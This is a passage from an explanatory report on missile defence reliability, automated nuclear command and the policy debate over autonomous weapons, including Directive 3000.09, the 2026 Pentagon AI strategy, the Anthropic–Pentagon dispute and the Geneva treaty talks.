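At CBO's average of $22 million each, the pause would add more than $130 billion to the cost of the first set of satellites. This calculation ignores the time interceptors need to accelerate, but it shows why a designer would want to remove the person even if they usually decided well.

### What has changed since the 1980s?

| | Strategic Defense Initiative | Golden Dome |
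|---|---|---|
| Attack used for planning or pricing | Up to 3,000 missiles at once | 10 missiles at once in CBO's design; official figure secret |
| Boost phase | Several minutes, perhaps one with faster-burning missiles | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Software | About 10 million new lines | New software joining existing systems; size unpublished |
| Decoys in space | Unsolved | Still a major problem |
| Full rehearsal | Impossible | Impossible |

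Computers are now fast enough to sort a few hundred objects a second, but speed does not answer Parnas's objections about unknown targets and unrealistic tests. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon was still looking for AI to "cut through the confusion of missile defense". A program needs examples to learn to recognise decoys, and an enemy has good reason to hide its best decoys until a war.

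Launching satellites has also become much cheaper, but this lowers the total cost only slightly. CBO assumed $500 per kilogram, less than typical prices today, and launches still came to under 5 percent of the cost of the space-based layer, so even free launches would save less than $40 billion out of some $740 billion. Most of the money goes on the satellites. Air resistance pulls them down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

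The strongest new evidence for the software comes from regional missile defence. Lieutenant General Heath Collins, the director of the Missile Defense Agency, told the senators that during recent fighting his staff analysed data from every weapon system daily, and that crews changed their tactics within a day of a change by the enemy. The agency had also sent out hundreds of updates in two years. Parnas thought military software needed this kind of repair in the field, though an attack with intercontinental missiles would still be too short to allow it.

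Golden Dome's designers also seem to want the close coordination that the Eastport panel advised against in 1985. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, an Army commander, described a network that could use "any sensor, best shooter", according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). Such a network is harder to test in parts. Guetlein says there will be no single point of failure and that some parts will be able to work alone if cut off. That would help if links broke, but not if the network had already passed a false track to every part.

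DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on software and on new links between sensors and weapons. This is better than the approach the Eastport panel criticised, in which contractors left the software until last. Guetlein calls both tests of the command system successful, and told Defense Daily that the first scored a "bullseye hit". He has withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell how difficult the tests were.

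### The test record of the ground-based interceptors

In the 1980s, the planners could cite very few interceptions in space. Between October 1999 and December 2023, the ground-based system hit its target in 12 of about 20 attempts. Counts differ slightly, partly because some include a trial in which the target failed. Hitting a warhead-sized object in space is clearly possible. Treating the attempts as 20 independent trials gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 36 to 81 percent for the success rate.

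Commanders would fire several interceptors at each warhead. In 2017 Trump said that American interceptors could knock out a missile "97 percent of the time". The test record yields that figure only if four interceptors each have a 60 percent chance and fail independently:

1 − 0.4<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.97.

It is doubtful that the interceptors fail independently of one another. A test in December 2010 failed because vibration affected the guidance unit, and interceptors of the same type were already in their silos. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a shared fault disables all four, and each interceptor's overall hit rate is still 60 percent. Roughly 11 percent of warheads would then get through instead of 3. Firing four at each target would also use up the 44 deployed interceptors on 11 targets, real or false.

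The tests were also easier than an attack would be. Testers chose the target's path, and crews knew roughly when it would come. The system was first tested against a target of intercontinental range in 2017, and first fired two interceptors at one target in 2019. The Pentagon's testing office has said the system has some ability to defend against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures".

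Testers have good reasons to script tests, because a test can cost more than $200 million and debris must not fall on anyone. But scripting limits what can be concluded from the record. To be 95 percent confident that an interceptor fails less than 10 percent of the time, testers would need 29 hits in a row, which would take about 35 years at the rate of testing from 1999 to 2023.

### Supporters, physicists and auditors

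Berkowitz told the senators that Golden Dome would complicate an enemy's planning, strengthen deterrence and save lives if deterrence failed. Senator Angus King asked why the threat of retaliation, which had worked against the Soviet Union, was no longer enough. Berkowitz answered that the United States now faced several nuclear rivals with more sophisticated missiles, and that stability should not depend on American society being vulnerable. The Atlantic Council says that better technology has made a comprehensive shield more achievable than it was in the 1980s.

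In 2025, a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that countering a rapid salvo of ten North Korean solid-fuel missiles in the boost phase would take about 16,000 orbiting interceptors, twice CBO's number. Much of the gap could come from assumptions about timing, since half a minute greatly changes how many interceptors are needed.

On either estimate, the attacker has the advantage. If it takes 7,800 interceptors to stop ten missiles launched at once, the defender must double the constellation to stop 20. CBO concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm its design with the forces they already have.

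That finding counts against the broader promises, but not against a shield against North Korea or one that only makes an attack less certain to succeed. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist who thinks CBO assumed too much about the design, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defence can protect the whole country all the time. Guetlein nevertheless told the senators that his system would protect "every American". The Strategic Defense Initiative's officials also promised more than its engineers planned for.

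### Perimeter and the people in the bunker

A decapitation strike also worried Soviet leaders, who wanted to be sure of retaliating even if one killed them. Their answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it partly from the recollections of Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it. In outline, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership could activate the system.
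2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checked whether its links to the top commanders still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker received the authority to launch.
5. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

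Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. The officers were a safeguard, but a weak one, since they would probably have had little information beyond what the system gave them. Yarynich saw another safeguard in the design, because a leader who was sure of retaliation could wait to see whether a warning was true instead of launching at once. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but how much is now left to people is not public.

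### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it that year in a similar statement on human control. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a related principle into law the next month.

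The statement with China covers less than the other promises. A government could keep it and still let a program decide which sensor readings indicate an attack, as long as a leader gave the final order. The 2022 wording also covers the information behind the decision, but it does not specify what the people involved must be able to check. None of these promises guarantees them access to the direct sensor data that showed the 1979 and 1980 alarms were false.

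### The case for automating nuclear launch

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the best-known American case for more automation in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019). They argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide how to respond and give an order. They proposed an AI-based system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was enthusiastic about military AI but made an exception for nuclear command.

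The shortage of time is real, but it is a weaker argument for automating nuclear decisions than for automating missile defence. An interceptor is useless if it launches too late, whereas a missile submarine at sea can usually retaliate hours or days after an attack, provided somebody survives to give the order. Better-protected communications and a clear line of succession would address the risk that nobody could give it, without making a false alarm more dangerous.

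### What a false launch costs

The rule for setting a firing threshold helps show how the two decisions differ. Suppose the harm is 1 for a wasted interceptor, 1,000 for a warhead that gets through, and 100,000 for a nuclear war. These values are invented, and only their rough proportions matter.

| Decision | Cost of firing at a false alarm | Cost of holding fire in a real attack | Fire if the chance of a real attack exceeds |
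|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor, no risk of escalation | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Interceptor, 1-in-1,000 risk that a mistake starts a war | 101 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Interceptor, 1-in-100 risk | 1,001 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Nuclear missile, with submarines able to retaliate later | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

If a false alarm would only waste interceptors, a missile defence system should fire on slight evidence of an attack. A nuclear missile should be launched only when an attack is almost certain. But if firing an interceptor carries even a small risk of escalation, the evidence required rises a long way towards the nuclear standard. That risk is greatest in the boost phase, when the target may be a rocket carrying a satellite.

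Ground-based interceptors carry some of the same risk. Those fired from Alaska at a North Korean missile would head in the general direction of Russia, whose radar operators might not know what they were. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert that reached President Boris Yeltsin, although Norway had announced the launch beforehand.

Both decisions can also depend on the same evidence. If a false satellite warning triggered an automatic shield, the officers advising the president might take the interceptor launches as confirmation of an attack, even though those launches were a response to the same warning.

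## How have claims about reliability shaped the rules on autonomous weapons?

Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to hit the right target faster and more often than people do, while opponents expect them to make targeting mistakes that nobody can foresee. These claims about reliability have shaped a detailed American policy on testing and human judgement, but have not yet led to a treaty. President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to update the policy.

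### Arguments about performance

Trump wrote that AI could "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his June order on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google whose companies supply Ukraine with the Bumblebee attack drone, has gone further, saying that one layer of drones to watch and another to strike would make it "essentially impossible" to invade a country by land. But Transformer reports that such drones still have short battery lives and are less accurate than skilled people.

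Others argue that opponents will use autonomous weapons anyway. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that a person always choose the target. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

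The official may well be right about the adversaries, but that does not show that a weapon would select targets correctly without a person. An enemy who removes the person gains an advantage only if the time saved matters more than the extra mistakes. That may be true for a ship with five seconds to stop a missile, but it is much less likely for a strike on a parked truck. The argument for removing the person is stronger where jamming cuts the link to the operator, as it often does in Ukraine, because the alternative may be not attacking.

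Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from fighters, partly because they miss subtle signs of what a person intends, a point it repeats in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross is more concerned that these weapons are hard to predict. Someone who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The laws of war still require that person to spare civilians, avoid excessive harm to them and take feasible precautions.

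### Which objections would better technology answer?

| Objection | Would a more reliable weapon answer it? |
|---|---|
| It cannot tell civilians from fighters | Yes, if realistic tests showed that it could |
| Its behaviour is hard to predict | Partly, because an enemy can create new conditions |
| It is hard to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes | Partly, because there would be fewer mistakes |
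| Armed groups and criminals could obtain it | No |
| It makes killing, and so war, easier | No |
| A machine should not decide to kill a person | No |

The claim about civilians could one day prove false, as Ronald Arkin expected, but no published trial seems to have shown this yet.

If a weapon kills the wrong person once in 10,000 attacks instead of once in 100, there are fewer deaths to answer for, but greater reliability doesn't settle who is responsible for each one. The UN human rights office has raised this problem. It has also warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could obtain weapons that target people, and greater reliability would make those weapons more useful to them as well.

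In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, says that taking people out of the decision makes killing easier, and so makes it easier to go to war. If he is right, a safer weapon could do more harm in total. Suppose an army makes 1,000 strikes a year and 2 percent, or 20, hit the wrong target. A better weapon cuts the rate to 0.5 percent, but because it is cheap and puts no soldiers at risk, the army makes 8,000 strikes a year, and 40 hit the wrong target.

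Some people would object even to an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who has proposed several limits on military AI, told NOTUS that "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." On this view, a person should weigh any decision to kill, because a program can match a man to a description but cannot understand what it means to end his life, however low its error rate.

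One reply is that artillery and mines already kill people whom nobody picked out individually. A gunner still decides where and when to fire, though this is less true of someone who lays a mine. Another reply is that if robots killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would let more civilians die for the sake of a principle. Someone who holds the principle can accept that, so the disagreement is about values and no test can settle it. But the principle also requires more than formal approval, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds, as the unnamed sources alleged about Lavender, has hardly weighed the decision.

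The objection applies mainly to weapons aimed at people, since few would say that an incoming missile deserves a human decision. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. With better technology, fewer weapons would count as unpredictable, but the proposed ban on targeting people would stay the same.

### What the American directive requires

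The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets conditions for these weapons, but an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular one. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

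The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A Pentagon official told NOTUS in 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong if it means that a person must approve each engagement, because the directive sets out an approval process for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

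Its demands on testing are more specific:

- Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show them the state of the system.
- After changes to the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work.
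- Someone must monitor whether a change in the weapon or its surroundings calls for new tests.

Several of these rules address faults that have already killed people or destroyed aircraft. A display showing the state of the IFF equipment would have helped the crew of Gettysburg in 2024. The rule on monitoring depends on people carrying it out, and in the 2026 audit three of ten project officials did not know whether anyone would do the monitoring.

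The directive is meant to reduce unintended engagements and keep them at "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It states that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing, which is sensible, since a weapon that never fires would avoid false engagements but be useless. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, so outsiders can't check a weapon against a published number. It makes a senior research official responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

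Its definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys. Under that definition, the Army could not call Patriot reliable on the grounds that its crews had made the final mistake.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The directive exempts weapons that a person supervises and that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they engage equipment and not people. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot would apparently qualify in that role. The exemption is reasonable because these tasks suit a machine, but it covers attacks on equipment with people inside, such as the aircraft flown by the three airmen whom Patriot killed in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through testing.

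Semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt from the senior review. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. The directive rules out a whole type of tank as a "specific target group", but it leaves unclear whether the drones may search for and attack the scattered tanks one by one.

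Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. That judgment is plainly right if the goal is a ban. The directive is much better as a set of engineering rules, but its weakness is that officials decide what counts as appropriate, sufficient and acceptable.

### What the January 2026 strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a new AI strategy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it. Its theme is speed, and it orders several changes that affect weapons:

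- Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must include a clause allowing "any lawful use".
- The department must use AI models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military applications.
- A new "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
- Suppliers' newest models should be in use within 30 days of their public release.
- The department's AI office must bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum.

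The memorandum's published text does not remove the requirement for human judgement, although Human Rights Watch wrote that the memorandum had "apparently removed" it. The text mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgement, and officials continued to treat the directive as in force. Trump ordered an update to it in June, which would have made little sense if Hegseth had already set it aside. However, the strategy has a classified annex, which could contain other instructions.

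Human Rights Watch still had reason to worry, because the strategy could weaken the directive without repealing it. Since the directive is a policy, not a statute, the new board could arguably waive parts of it. The directive itself allows waivers only from the senior review, and only the deputy secretary can grant them, in cases of urgent military need. It also requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's ethical principles and its "responsible AI" strategy. If the AI office rewrites that guidance, the directive's requirements will change even though its wording stays the same.

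The passage on testing is ambiguous. Hegseth called for removing "blockers" to a list of activities that includes data sharing, testing and certification. He may have meant that testers should face fewer obstacles. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. That makes the second reading more likely.

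The 30-day target can leave too little time to gather evidence of reliability. Showing an error rate below 1 percent would take about 300 error-free trials, so testers would have to run ten a day, then start again with the next model. For an error rate below one in 1,000, they would have to run 100 a day. Running that many trials is easy for a program that summarises documents, but much harder for one that identifies targets in a battle.

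### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. In contract negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reliability as one reason for the refusal on weapons. Transformer quotes him as saying that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that the company would not knowingly put American troops and civilians at risk. But he thought such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable.

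According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. This is an argument about authority, and it does not depend on Claude being reliable enough to control a weapon. Someone could think that Amodei was right about the technology and still want elected governments, not suppliers, to decide how to use it. A government could also be unwise to use an unreliable weapon even if it has the authority to do so.

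Amodei's claim is plausible because there is no battlefield data comparable to Waymo's driving records, and language models gave inconsistent answers in simulated crises. But no published test seems to have measured how often a current model would choose the wrong target if it controlled a weapon, so neither side could support its position with an error rate.

On 27 February Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Klare says the designation essentially barred the company from federal contracts, although many agencies continued to use Claude in some way.

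Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Human Rights Watch reported that OpenAI had accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI also published limits, including a ban on the Pentagon using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce that ban by keeping its models only in data centres, reasoning that a weapon that makes its own decisions needs the model on board.

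Transformer gives two reasons to doubt that this is enough. First, a model in a data centre can still carry out most of the steps before an attack, while a smaller program on the drone makes the final decision. Second, OpenAI promised human control only where law, regulation or department policy requires it. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so that promise may add little for weapons the directive allows.

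Anthropic's own limit was also narrow. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war against Iran. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS writes that the strike drew scrutiny to the use of models such as Claude in identifying targets, but does not say that Claude picked out the school. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not prevent this kind of mistake, because a person can approve an attack based on bad data.

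Trump's June memorandum strengthened the government's position against its suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. This is also a concern about reliability, because a weapon that its supplier can switch off might fail during an attack. If read strictly, the rule could also prevent OpenAI from blocking uses that break the company's limits. The dispute with Anthropic was still in federal court in September.

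### Rewriting the directive

The June memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing and for reliable AI, and defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is close to the standard engineering definition, but it leaves out how long the system must perform, which was the critical factor in the Patriot failure at Dhahran. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version of the directive yet.

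A week after the order, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he worried a rapid update could compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but thought Congress should write human judgement into law.

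The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill in June that would do so. As Liang describes it, the bill would require weapons to let people supervise and stop them, and to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses in one place, which would give investigators much better evidence than they have had for most past accidents. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate committee's rules.

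Hegseth has begun Project Agincourt to create a separate military command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The project's leaders wrote in October that exercises and combat performance would decide which weapons the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a better basis than a manufacturer's promises. But units in combat notice missed targets much more readily than strikes on the wrong targets, so the Pentagon could end up choosing weapons by their hit rate alone.

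### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules would be legally binding.

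Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries wanted such rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Any of the treaty's 128 parties can block a decision. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

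The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported a UN resolution the previous month calling for negotiations on an instrument.

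Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept new rules under the treaty, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine depends on self-guiding drones and is fighting an enemy that uses autonomous weapons, so its position is some evidence against the idea that limits are too dangerous for a country under threat.

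The Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, expects the experts to help decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate. A ban on weapons that target people would be fairly easy to word, but a ban on unpredictable weapons would need a test of predictability. Such a test is hard to write; the American directive still has no figure for acceptable error more than ten years after the Pentagon first issued it.

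InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials want countries to prepare for talks outside the convention. No single country could then block a treaty, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out.
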